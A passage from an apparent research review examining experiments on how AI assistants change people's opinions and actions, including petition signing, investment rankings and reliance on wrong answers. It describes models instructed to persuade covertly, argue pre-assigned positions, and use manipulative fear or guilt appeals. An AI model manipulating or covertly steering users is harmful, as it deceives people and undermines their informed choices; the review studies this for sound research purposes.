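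Each person also tended to give similar answers every week. In one statistical model, measured features of the people and conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Allowing each person to have their own typical level raised this to 55%. Some people who consistently reported more change may be easier to persuade, while others may just tend to choose the right-hand side of a slider. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no control group of people who discussed something unrelated.

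Agreeableness did not predict opinion change in the flood-budget experiment, which compared ratings before and after. Traits that predict whether people feel persuaded may therefore not predict whether their opinions change.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) directly measured changes in how 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), read aloud ChatGPT's arguments against their judgment, and then rated it again.

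About a third of the participants reversed their judgment in each dilemma:

| | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The difference between the age groups in how often they reversed their judgment was not quite significant (p = .08), but older adults' ratings moved further in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, those who reversed scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't.

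Age may not be the reason for the difference. Only 12% of the older adults had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the students, so some of them may have been responding to the novelty of the technology. They also read the arguments aloud in a room with an experimenter who had just reminded them of their first answer, and older participants might have felt more pressure to reconsider. In addition, no group answered twice without seeing the arguments.

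Doubt predicted reversals more consistently than age did. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment in both dilemmas, and people with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. Doubtful people may be easier to persuade, but they may also be closer to the point where an answer counts as reversed. Someone wavering between 3 and 4 on the scale needs to move only one step, and might do so just because they are asked again.

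Trust in AI was the best predictor of reported opinion change in the Italian experiment, but it did not significantly predict actual reversals in this one. The comparison is limited because this experiment had a small sample and used a different trust questionnaire, which participants filled in after the dilemmas.

### Teaching people about AI

Both of those experiments compare people who already differ. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, instead tried to change what people knew. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to watch a video about the history of AI or to complete LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which users play a language model being trained. An AI then asked them to donate to a charity, asked for money without giving a good cause, or recommended a "featured" hotel.

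People who completed the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI steered them toward than people who watched the video (p = .045). An assistant that succeeded with 50% of people after the video would succeed with about 37% after the tutorial. The confidence interval is wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

Of the three experiments, only this one shows a cause on the user's side, because Fan and colleagues assigned the tutorial at random. They call the outcome persuasion, but it was a payment or a choice of hotel. In this report's terms, a donation that the AI asked for is a persuaded action, and choosing the hotel it recommended is reliance. The payments were also simulated, and participants knew they would not be charged. Nobody recorded participants' opinions of the charity or the hotels before and after the conversation.

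The tutorial may have affected people's impressions differently from their choices. After completing it, people rated the hotel assistant as more persuasive than the control group did (5.2 against 4.4 on a 7-point scale), but chose its featured hotel less often. Finding an assistant persuasive isn't the same as being persuaded by it, so this is only a hint that changed opinions and followed advice can diverge.

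It is also unclear what the tutorial taught users. It raised their self-rated AI literacy, but these ratings didn't predict who complied, and trust fell equally after the tutorial and the video. The tutorial explained how models learn, but it also had users choose persuasive messages about losing weight and showed them how an AI uses emotional appeals. Learning to recognize those techniques could explain the tutorial's effect on compliance. Testing a tutorial without the persuasion examples would show whether knowing how AI works is enough to produce that effect.

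### How much depends on design?

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, post-training and use of personal information would raise persuasion from 9.4 points for an average version to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%. Developers therefore have considerable control over how persuasive an assistant is. But the average version already achieves 59% of that maximum persuasive effect, so the most important design choice may be whether the assistant argues for one side.

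The effect of tone in the flood-budget experiment looks suspiciously large compared with these figures. Warmth alone appeared to reduce persuasion by 7.5 points, more than the 6.5 points that the best combination of techniques would add. Opinions about an invented city may be unusually easy to shift, but such a small experiment probably also exaggerated the effect.

There is therefore good evidence that information and post-training affect how persuasive an assistant is, but much less that tone or personal information does. The user's starting opinion also matters. People who initially disagreed moved 5.8 points more than the average participant, almost as much as the best design would add, so the prediction that users' characteristics have little or no effect on persuasion is too strong.

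The evidence is too weak to show whether trust or personality affects how far an assistant moves someone's opinion. A proper test would measure these traits in advance, randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, and compare the effect in people with high and low trust. If an assistant moved trusting people 2 points further than distrustful ones, and ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 12,500 people. With 770 people, as in the Italian project, the difference would have to be about 8 points to be detected as often. Hackenburg and colleagues had six times as many participants as are needed to detect a 2-point difference, so adding a short questionnaire about trust to the start of a similar experiment would probably be enough.

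## What decides whether someone follows an AI's advice?

Some people follow an AI's advice without ever checking it, and others check everything. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half the time and a button that opened Google's results for each question. Of these people, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. If everyone had decided by coin toss each time, about three people would have consulted such websites on all six questions and about three on none.

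This seems to support the idea that reliance depends on the user, although checking an answer is different from rejecting it. Several experiments from 2026 show that changing the assistant also changes how often people follow its advice.

Two earlier experiments raised doubts about whether people would catch an AI's mistakes. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes followed an AI's advice against clear evidence, even when this had bad consequences for themselves and others. Kim and colleagues (2024) let people search the web while they answered medical questions with an AI's help. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it. The browsing log from *The Decision to Verify* shows how consistent each person is.

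### How much checking depends on the person

Yazan and colleagues analysed the log with a statistical model in which each person has an underlying inclination to check. Other influences, which vary from one decision to the next, can lead the person to check or not.

After the model accounts for trust, AI literacy and other measured factors, people's inclinations to visit non-AI websites have a variance of 28.5. In this kind of model, the influences that vary between decisions always have a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Differences between the six questions added nothing. The published figures therefore imply:

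share of variation between people = 28.5 / (28.5 + 3.29) = 0.90

About 90% of the remaining variation in the inclination to check is between people rather than between decisions by the same person. Under the model, a typical participant would check about 61% of the time. Someone whose inclination was one standard deviation stronger would check more than 99% of the time, and someone one standard deviation weaker would check less than 1%.

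The same calculation for agreeing with the chatbot gives a much smaller share. People's inclinations to agree had a variance of 2.00, and differences between questions added 0.09:

share of variation between people = 2.00 / (2.00 + 0.09 + 3.29) = 0.37

People were therefore far more consistent in whether they checked than in whether they agreed.

Neither share measures how much the assistant's design matters. All the participants used the same chatbot, apart from its tone, so the rest of its design could not explain differences between them, though changing it might still have affected everyone. All six questions were also obscure factual ones. A mixture of trivial questions and questions about medicine doses would probably have produced more variation within each person.

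The 90% may also partly reflect a single decision about how much effort to put into a paid survey. When participants described how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 gave conditions for checking, such as an answer that sounded wrong. But only 54 people visited non-AI websites for some questions and not for others, so at least 61 of the 115 used these websites for every question or for none. Some of them may have been selective in other ways, such as by asking the chatbot further questions. Only about 26 people never messaged the chatbot or visited any other source.

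The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the browser extension that logged participants' visits.

### Trust, and whether checking helped

Trust in chatbots predicted checking better than any other measured characteristic. In the model, a typical participant has about a 61% chance of visiting a non-AI website, while one whose trust is one standard deviation higher has about a 9% chance. But trust accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Habit, curiosity, available time or other unmeasured factors could explain the rest.

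Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, though they treat it as something people already had when they started. By then, people who checked the answers had had several chances to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check.

People who visited more non-AI websites were no less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers, and no more accurate overall. The choice of questions helps explain this, because someone who checked could easily find support for a wrong answer. The researchers chose topics on which online sources conflict, and took each wrong answer from the most common misleading one in search results. For example, Colombia has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, but the chatbot sometimes said it was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article appeared to confirm that.

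People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, and the researchers recommend checking with a second AI tool. But the same person wasn't more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. The people who used several AI tools may have been better at finding information anyway. Or people may have used more tools on harder questions, which would hide a real benefit.

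### Warmth and the difficulty of the question

The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but it opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis, and offered to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, warmth about doubled the odds that people agreed with it (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = .030). For a typical participant, that would raise the chance of agreeing from about 35% to 53%.

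Warmth may make people agree with a chatbot more often whether or not its answer is right. Yazan and colleagues suggest instead that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when they are uncertain, because its effect was significant for wrong answers but not for right ones. However, the coefficient for right answers (0.66, p = .057) was almost the same as for wrong answers. The evidence is also modest, because the 95% confidence interval for wrong answers runs from an 8% increase in the odds of agreeing to almost a fourfold increase, and the effect across all answers was smaller and not significant (0.47, p = .077).

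Warmth had no detectable effect on decisions in the flood-budget experiment, although participants noticed the friendlier tone about equally in both experiments. The difference in results could be chance, since the flood-budget experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase. It could also come from the task, because people deciding on a budget can consider what the city needs, while those choosing between two conflicting facts may have little besides the AI's tone to guide them.

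People's agreement with the chatbot depended more on how hard they thought a question was for it than on how much they trusted it. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were 85% lower when they rated the question one standard deviation harder, and twice as high when their trust was one standard deviation higher. But people were poor judges of when the chatbot would struggle, because higher difficulty ratings also went with 79% lower odds of agreeing with a right answer.

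It is difficult to tell whether the user or the situation explains this result. One participant may think that chatbots struggle with everything, while another may think that this one struggles with legal history, and the statistical model combines the two. The researchers could separate them by splitting each rating into the person's average and the deviation from it, as they did for web visits. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing their answers, so some may have explained their disagreement with the chatbot by calling the question hard.

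### Does AI literacy protect people?

Three sets of findings on AI literacy seem to conflict. In *The Decision to Verify*, when the chatbot was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in self-rated literacy (p = .012). In the flood-budget experiment, people who rated their literacy higher were more likely to follow the assistant's advice. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They think this is because people with low literacy are more likely to see AI as magical, especially when it does something that seems to require human qualities.

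The experiments measured literacy differently, which could explain part of the conflict. Tully and colleagues tested knowledge with questions that had right answers, while the other two experiments asked people to rate themselves. Someone who overestimates their knowledge would score high on a self-rating and low on a test. If many of the self-described experts in the flood-budget experiment were overconfident, Tully and colleagues might have classified them as having low literacy.

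But self-rating can't explain why the first two experiments differ, because both asked people how familiar they were with seven AI-related terms. A better explanation is that they measured different outcomes. Whether to reject the flood budget was a matter of judgment, while choosing Venezuela was a factual error. A knowledgeable person could reasonably accept a debatable argument about spending and also notice a factual error. Tully and colleagues measured a third outcome, eagerness to use AI, which differs from following its advice because a person can be eager to use an AI and still reject much of what it recommends.

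Literacy may not have reduced reliance in *The Decision to Verify*. It didn't predict whether people checked, and it didn't significantly reduce agreement with wrong answers (p = .372). Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one, and more literate participants may have been better at choosing among the other three. If so, literacy helped people find the right answer without making them warier of the chatbot, but the estimates are too imprecise to show this clearly.

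Literacy also overlaps with experience. Frequent chatbot users rated their literacy higher (a correlation of .41) and trusted chatbots more, but Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their model. The tutorial that Fan and colleagues tested is better evidence that teaching people can reduce compliance. A useful next experiment would be to give the same people a knowledge test and a self-rating, then a mix of right and wrong advice.

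### Tailored advice about investments

In the flood-budget experiment, tailoring the assistant's examples to the user had no detectable effect on decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports a clear effect from a different kind of tailoring. In its experiment, 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and their prospects were similar enough to justify any order. Participants then discussed the companies with an assistant and ranked them again.

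The software assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and the assistant argued for it throughout. With style-based personalization, the assistant matched its manner to the participant's personality, using exclamation marks and emojis with an extravert, for example. With context-based personalization, it connected each argument to the participant's age, job, income, household or values. Neither kind of personalization changed the recommendation, the evidence or the order of the arguments.

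| | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Style-based personalization | 41% | 53% |
| Context-based personalization | 35% | 59% |

Context-based personalization also moved people closer to the assistant's ranking, but style-based personalization didn't. The effect of style on how many people changed their ranking was not significant after correcting for multiple outcomes. However, the effects of context and style on how many people changed their ranking differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show that context matters more than style for whether people change their ranking.

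The two experiments on tailoring may have had different results because the personal details were relevant to only one of the decisions. A nurse's work has nothing to do with how much a city should spend on flood barriers, but an investor's age and income affect how much risk makes sense. An argument that mentions them may therefore give the investor a better reason to change the ranking, or at least seem to. The results may also differ because the stock assistant recommended a specific ranking, while the flood assistant never said what to do.

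Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. After the conversation, their ratings of the assistant's first choice had risen by about 27 points relative to its last choice, with or without context-based personalization. Personalization therefore changed the rankings without detectably changing the ratings, which is almost the reverse of the flood-budget result. This is only suggestive, because the study could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points in the ratings, and nobody tested whether the two effects differed. But it doesn't fit the idea that an assistant's design changes opinions without changing decisions.

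People also didn't need to think better of the assistant to follow its advice. Those who received context-based personalization said the assistant had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it significantly more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

Of the participants who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of those who called themselves advanced or expert, though this difference wasn't significant after correction. The more experienced investors rated the assistant as more ethical and sincere but moved less towards its ranking. Participants who initially disagreed more with the assistant moved further towards its ranking, but they started further away and closed no larger a share of the gap than anyone else.

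### Learning from the assistant's mistakes

People can respond to an AI assistant's accuracy only if they find out how accurate it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again.

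In the third experiment, with 420 students, the first four discussions gave the AI a track record. It argued for the right answer in all four or for the wrong answer in all four. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with the AI each time, while others only saw a message saying that one answer was correct, without reasons.

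| Switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Message only, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Message only, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed a previously accurate AI about three times as often as an inaccurate one. Without feedback, the track record made no significant difference, and nearly half of the people whose AI had made four wrong arguments in a row still let it talk them out of a correct answer.

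Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting the AI and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. Their third experiment suggests that people can also gain trust. Feedback lowered the inaccurate AI's persuasion rate from 48% to 21% and raised the accurate AI's from 38% to 67%. Each change is about three times its standard error. In the first two experiments, trust had little room to grow, because the AI persuaded about nine in ten people on the fifth question even without feedback.

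Because these questions are factual, the conversations don't separate persuasion from reliance. The messages come closer, because they gave no reasons, yet feedback showing a good track record still made people follow them more often than feedback showing a bad one. This resembles Carla's deference in the boiler example. Reasons also mattered, because conversations persuaded 42% of people overall and messages only 17%.

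The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. On the final question, 90% of people adopted the AI's answer if it had been right four times, compared with 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, which wasn't a significant difference. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, so people may have followed its advice more often because its arguments were better, not because they trust machines more.

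Participants' confidence in their own answers also mattered. In the third experiment, each additional 10 points of initial confidence was associated with about 24% lower odds of switching. Confidence is a characteristic of the user, but it varies from question to question, so the same person may keep their answer to a probability question and switch on a physics one.

### Clarifying questions and explanations

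Some assistants ask about the user's preferences before giving advice. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of the participants two clarifying questions. Two of its three responses then broke one of the requirements it had received.

The questions raised the share of correct responses that people accepted unchanged from 61% to 76%, and the share of flawed ones from 39% to 52%. People who had answered the questions spent less time reading each response, an average of 55 seconds rather than 81.

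The researchers think that answering questions makes people feel understood and less inclined to look for mistakes. The shorter reading times support this, but the questions also improved the responses. An assistant that asked whether users wanted to install the lock themselves could fit its advice to the answer, while the version that didn't ask had to pick an option at random. Some people in the group without questions may have asked for changes simply because the response didn't suit them. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at paragraphs that contained a mistake, acceptance rose from 57% to 66%, but the increase wasn't significant. People also weren't significantly less likely to report the mistake.

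There is better evidence that questions can distract people from mistakes on the same subject. Suppose a user needs a lock installed within a week and, when asked, tells the assistant they want to install it themselves. The assistant then recommends a self-install lock that takes two weeks to arrive. People reported such mistakes in 23% of cases, compared with 37% when the mistake concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. But the advice containing the mistake also matched the user's stated preference, which may have made it more attractive. Testing an assistant that asks the questions and then ignores the answers would show whether asking alone produces the effect.

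Explanations also increased reliance in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, but more persuasive wording did not increase it further. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above its level when people saw the prediction alone (p = .03), and people took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive ones. The exaggerated language in those explanations may have put people off. Participants also learned after each of their 20 decisions whether they had been right, so they could have discovered that a confident explanation can accompany a wrong prediction.

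An assistant's wording can also reduce reliance. Kim and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test expressions of uncertainty. People relied less on answers when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

### Which features change reliance?

The table compares several effects as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the feature doubled the odds of following the AI, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. Most of the ratios and intervals were calculated from the published estimates. Because the tasks differed so much, only large gaps between the ratios mean much.

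| Feature of the assistant | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad track record, with feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 12 | 3.8 to 39 |
| Conversation rather than a bare answer (Jones and colleagues) | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.8 |
| Arguments tied to the user's circumstances (*Annie, Are You Okay?*) | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Warm tone, wrong answers (Yazan and colleagues) | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
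| Manner matched to personality (*Annie, Are You Okay?*) | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Clarifying questions, flawed responses (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.7 | not published (p = .034) |
| Good rather than bad track record, no feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.6 |

Features of the assistant clearly change how much people rely on its advice, so the simplest version of the claim that changed opinions and followed advice have different causes is wrong. The best-supported effects come from features that give people a reason to follow the advice, such as arguments, a connection to their own circumstances, or evidence that the assistant has been right before. An assistant's manner seems to matter less. Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in one experiment but had no detectable effect on decisions in another. Matching the user's personality and using more persuasive wording had no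 reliable effect. Clarifying questions probably increase reliance, but it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from the questions and how much from better answers.

Users differ greatly in whether they check an AI's answers. There is less evidence that a stable trait determines whether they follow those answers. Trust is the best candidate, but the main experiment measured it too late to show that it was a cause. People's confidence in their own answer and their sense of how hard the question is for the AI also predict whether they follow the AI's answer, and both can change from one question to the next.

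The largest effect in the table depends on feedback, which often comes from neither the assistant nor the user. If an assistant recommends repairing a boiler and the boiler then fails in January, the homeowner learns something about the assistant. But someone who turned down a job on an assistant's advice may never find out whether the advice was good.

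## Do conversations that change minds also change actions?

In those experiments, the AI advised people on a question or choice they already faced. But an assistant can also urge people to do something they weren't considering, such as signing a petition. Experiments with petitions can show whether the conversations that change opinions most also change behaviour most. They can't show what makes people follow advice, because signing in response to such urging is a persuaded action rather than reliance on advice.

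### Real petitions and real money

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report two experiments with adults in the United Kingdom, one in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and one in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so there were 14,779 participants in total. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the largest of the studies that measured only opinions.

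The researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions. One asked for seats in parliament to match each party's share of the vote, and another asked for asylum seekers to be allowed to work. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on 7-point scales. They then talked for about seven minutes to a language model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. For most participants, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth were in a control group and talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

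Afterwards everyone rated their support again and had a chance to sign. Signing meant entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organization, and clicking a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

| Action | Increase compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition (first experiment) | 12.8 percentage points |
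| Signed the petition (second experiment) | 19.7 percentage points |
| Kept a donation with the organization instead of switching it to another charity (first) | 11.3 percentage points |
| Gave a £0.25 donation to the organization (second) | 6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated (first) | 4.9 percentage points |
| Clicks, out of 100, in a dull task that raised money (first) | 2.3 clicks |

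Because the researchers assigned the conversations at random, they can attribute the large effect on behaviour to the assistant. The effects were smaller for actions that required money or effort. Participants gave only about £0.08 more of their own bonuses, which ranged from £0.50 to £4. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

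The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points could have several causes, since the second experiment used newer models, new prompts and two new petitions. One prompt was used in both experiments and raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second, so the new prompts probably don't explain the whole increase.

The control group saw the same petition and button, but heard no arguments for the cause, and no assistant urged them to sign. The experiments had no group in which the assistant asked people to sign without giving arguments, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the request. Experiments on advice have the same gap when they lack a group that gets a recommendation without reasons.

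The participants were also paid to talk to the assistant. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations outside a paid survey.

### What changed attitudes and what got signatures

In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 versions of the assistant by combining five models with three kinds of prompt. One prompt told the model to give facts about the issue, and another told it to give facts about the organization. The third was drawn at random from a pool of 200 persuasive prompts.

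In the second experiment, they compared eight strategies. The three most effective for signing were:

- a combined strategy, in which the model could choose freely among the other seven (23.7 points)
- implementation intentions, which means helping people plan exactly when, where and how they will act (21.2 points)
- commitment escalation, which means leading people from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge (20.6 points).

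Giving facts about the issue came last, at 16.2 points. The other four strategies fell in between: stirring emotions, telling people they are the kind of person who acts on their values, getting them to imagine regretting inaction, and showing what one person's action achieves.

Facts about the issue did much better at changing attitudes, as they had in the earlier study of opinions. In the first experiment, the prompt that asked for facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with about 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, asking for facts was among the best strategies for attitudes and the worst for signing.

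The issue facts fell about 4 points short of the average for the other strategies. If about 40% of people signed, that gap is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. But the facts still had a large effect, 16.2 points, and the researchers had chosen the other techniques because earlier work suggested they make people act. The combined strategy led the next best by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance.

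The strategies gave people different experiences but had fairly similar effects on signing. Participants rated how strongly they had felt what each strategy was meant to produce, such as regret or a sense of having made a plan, and the ratings were generally highest for the strategy that targeted that feeling. The features the strategies shared, including the request to sign, may have mattered more than their differences.

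The effects on attitudes were much less uniform, ranging from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no statistically significant effect on support. All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, so at least one led many more people to sign while leaving average support almost unchanged.

The warm, untailored assistant in the flood-budget experiment showed a similar pattern, but the petition experiments are better evidence because they had a control group.

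A rough calculation also suggests that most of the effect on signing didn't come from increased support. If people's inclinations to sign follow a bell curve, raising the signing rate by 19.7 points requires a shift of at least half a standard deviation. That is more than three times the 0.15 standard deviation rise in average support for the petitions, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

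### How strong is the evidence for separate mechanisms?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the versions that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. They found almost no correlation, and concluded that attitudes and behaviour probably change through different mechanisms. For the second experiment, they registered this analysis and the analyses involving learning before collecting the data.

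Each data point in such a correlation is a version of the assistant, not a person. The correlation therefore shows whether versions that change attitudes more also get more signatures, but not whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

With so few data points, a correlation is very imprecise. The usual way to calculate its 95% confidence interval is to convert it with Fisher's transformation, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back. For the correlation of .05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment:

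transformed correlation = artanh(.05) = 0.050

standard error = 1 / √(15 − 3) = 0.289

interval = tanh(0.050 ± 1.96 × 0.289) = −.47 to .55

All the intervals in the table below come from this calculation and don't appear in the paper. "Learning" is participants' average rating, from 0 to 100, of how much new information they learned from the conversation.

| Correlation across versions (95% interval) | First experiment, 15 versions | Second experiment, 8 strategies |
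|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes and effect on signing | .05 (−.47 to .55) | .18 (−.60 to .79) |
| Learning and effect on attitudes | .87 (.65 to .96) | .85 (.36 to .97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −.15 (−.62 to .39) | −.16 (−.78 to .61) |

The top row is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Combining the two experiments gives a correlation of about .09, with an interval from −.37 to .51. This interval rules out a near-perfect match between the two rankings, but not a moderate one.

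The narrow range of the signing effects makes a correlation harder to find. When strategies really differ by only a few points, chance accounts for more of the differences that researchers observe. The test for differences between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.42, and chance alone would give about 7 on average. So the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences is roughly:

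(22.42 − 7) / 22.42 = 0.69

Chance variation of this size would multiply a true correlation by about √0.69, or 0.83. A true correlation of .5 would appear as about .4 on average, even if the researchers had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly. The shrinkage was probably greater in the first experiment, which had about 430 people per version, compared with about 1,000 per strategy in the second.

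The other two rows are better evidence. Versions that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more, but the same learning scores didn't predict signing. The correlation with attitudes shows that even 15 or 8 versions are enough to reveal a strong relationship where one exists. Williams's test, which compares correlations that share a variable, gives p < .001 for the difference in the first experiment and about .01 in the second (calculated here from the published figures). Chance variation in the signing effects can't easily explain the difference either, since it would reduce a correlation of .85 only to about .7.

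This still doesn't show that learning causes attitudes to change. People reported their learning after the conversation, and they may have given high ratings on everything to an assistant that impressed them. But the result is good evidence that whatever made some versions better at changing attitudes did little to help them get signatures.

### Do attitudes usually predict which message works?

Earlier research on persuasive messages found a much closer match. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, such as whether a leaflet describes the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting. Measuring behaviour is often impractical, so he wanted to know whether campaigners could test messages without it. He found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions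 and behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour.

O'Keefe's main finding is that effects on attitudes and behaviour usually correspond. The petition paper cites him among research showing that they "do not always correspond", which may be literally true but doesn't reflect that main finding.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the intervals for the petition experiments include moderate positive correlations. Also, if most variations in a message make little difference to any outcome, their average effects on attitudes and behaviour will look similar, even if researchers can't use the effects on one to predict which variation will most change the other in a particular campaign.

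The kind of attitude measured also matters. The petition researchers asked whether people supported the petition, but someone can strongly support a petition without wanting to give an organization their email address. Participants also said whether they were willing to sign before they reached the signing page. This intention is closer to the action than support is, and the researchers could check whether it better predicts completed signatures. If it does, O'Keefe's advice to test messages on intentions would still hold for conversations with AI.

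Broad comparisons, such as AI against human persuaders, may also hold for both attitudes and behaviour even when finer comparisons between persuasion strategies don't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders extends from changing attitudes to raising real money for charity. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. So information can help move people to act, at least when it concerns the action and not just the issue. The information strategy that came last in the petition experiments described the issue.

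### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the two effects also occurred mainly in different people. The assistant changed attitudes mostly among participants who hadn't already supported the petition, and it increased signing mostly among those who had. In the first experiment, the researchers counted people as supporters if they had answered 6 or 7 on the 7-point scale.

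They relate this to the distinction political scientists draw between persuasion and mobilization. A participant who has opposed facial recognition for years doesn't need convincing, but he may need someone to ask him to sign a petition. Facts about wrongful arrests might move another participant, who thinks facial recognition is mostly useful, from 2 to 4 on the scale. That is a large change of opinion, but she still has no reason to sign.

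This could explain how a strategy can get signatures while barely changing average support, and could help explain the lack of correlation. Facts about an issue may be especially useful for people who are undecided or opposed, and plans and pledges for people who already agree. The overall rankings of strategies by change in support and by signatures would then depend on different people. The researchers could test this with their public data by calculating the correlation separately for supporters and non-supporters.

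One mechanism might be enough to explain this pattern, though. Suppose people sign when their inclination to do so exceeds 70 out of 100, and a conversation adds 15 points to everybody's. A supporter who starts at 60 will sign and an opponent who starts at 20 won't, even though the assistant had the same effect on both. This could explain the signing results but not the smaller changes in supporters' attitudes. Supporters whose attitudes start at 6 or 7 have little room to move up, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't produce the pattern.

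These analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to them in advance, so the finding needs confirming. But the part about opinions agrees with the earlier study, in which people who initially disagreed with the assistant also changed their opinions more than average. If the part about actions is also right, people who already agree with the assistant are harder to persuade but easier to move to action.

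### Readiness to act on any opinion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, seems well suited to checking the petition results. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards with arguments for one side. The researchers then measured their beliefs and behaviour.

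Some participants talked to a version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table compares these participants with those who read the cards. Its percentages come from the published counts.

| | Changed sides, among those who first disagreed (cards → AI) | Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser (cards → AI) | Gave up or risked money (cards → AI) |
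|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% → 49% | 34% → 40% | 12% → 15% |
| Investment | 35% → 65% | 17% → 20% | 52% → 62% |
| Supplement | 46% → 55% | 20% → 21% | 10% → 11% |

The AI changed more people's beliefs than the cards did in all three tasks. Its effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. Of the six comparisons in the last two columns, only the increases in petition signing and in money risked on investments were statistically significant.

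The behavioural measures can't show that changed beliefs only partly turn into changed behaviour, because the action offered to participants always matched the opinion they ended up with. Someone whom the AI had persuaded to support a policy saw a petition in favour of it, and someone who still opposed the policy saw a petition against it. Signatures on either petition counted equally. Likewise, people risked money on whichever investment strategy they had settled on, and paid for a trial of whichever supplement they preferred.

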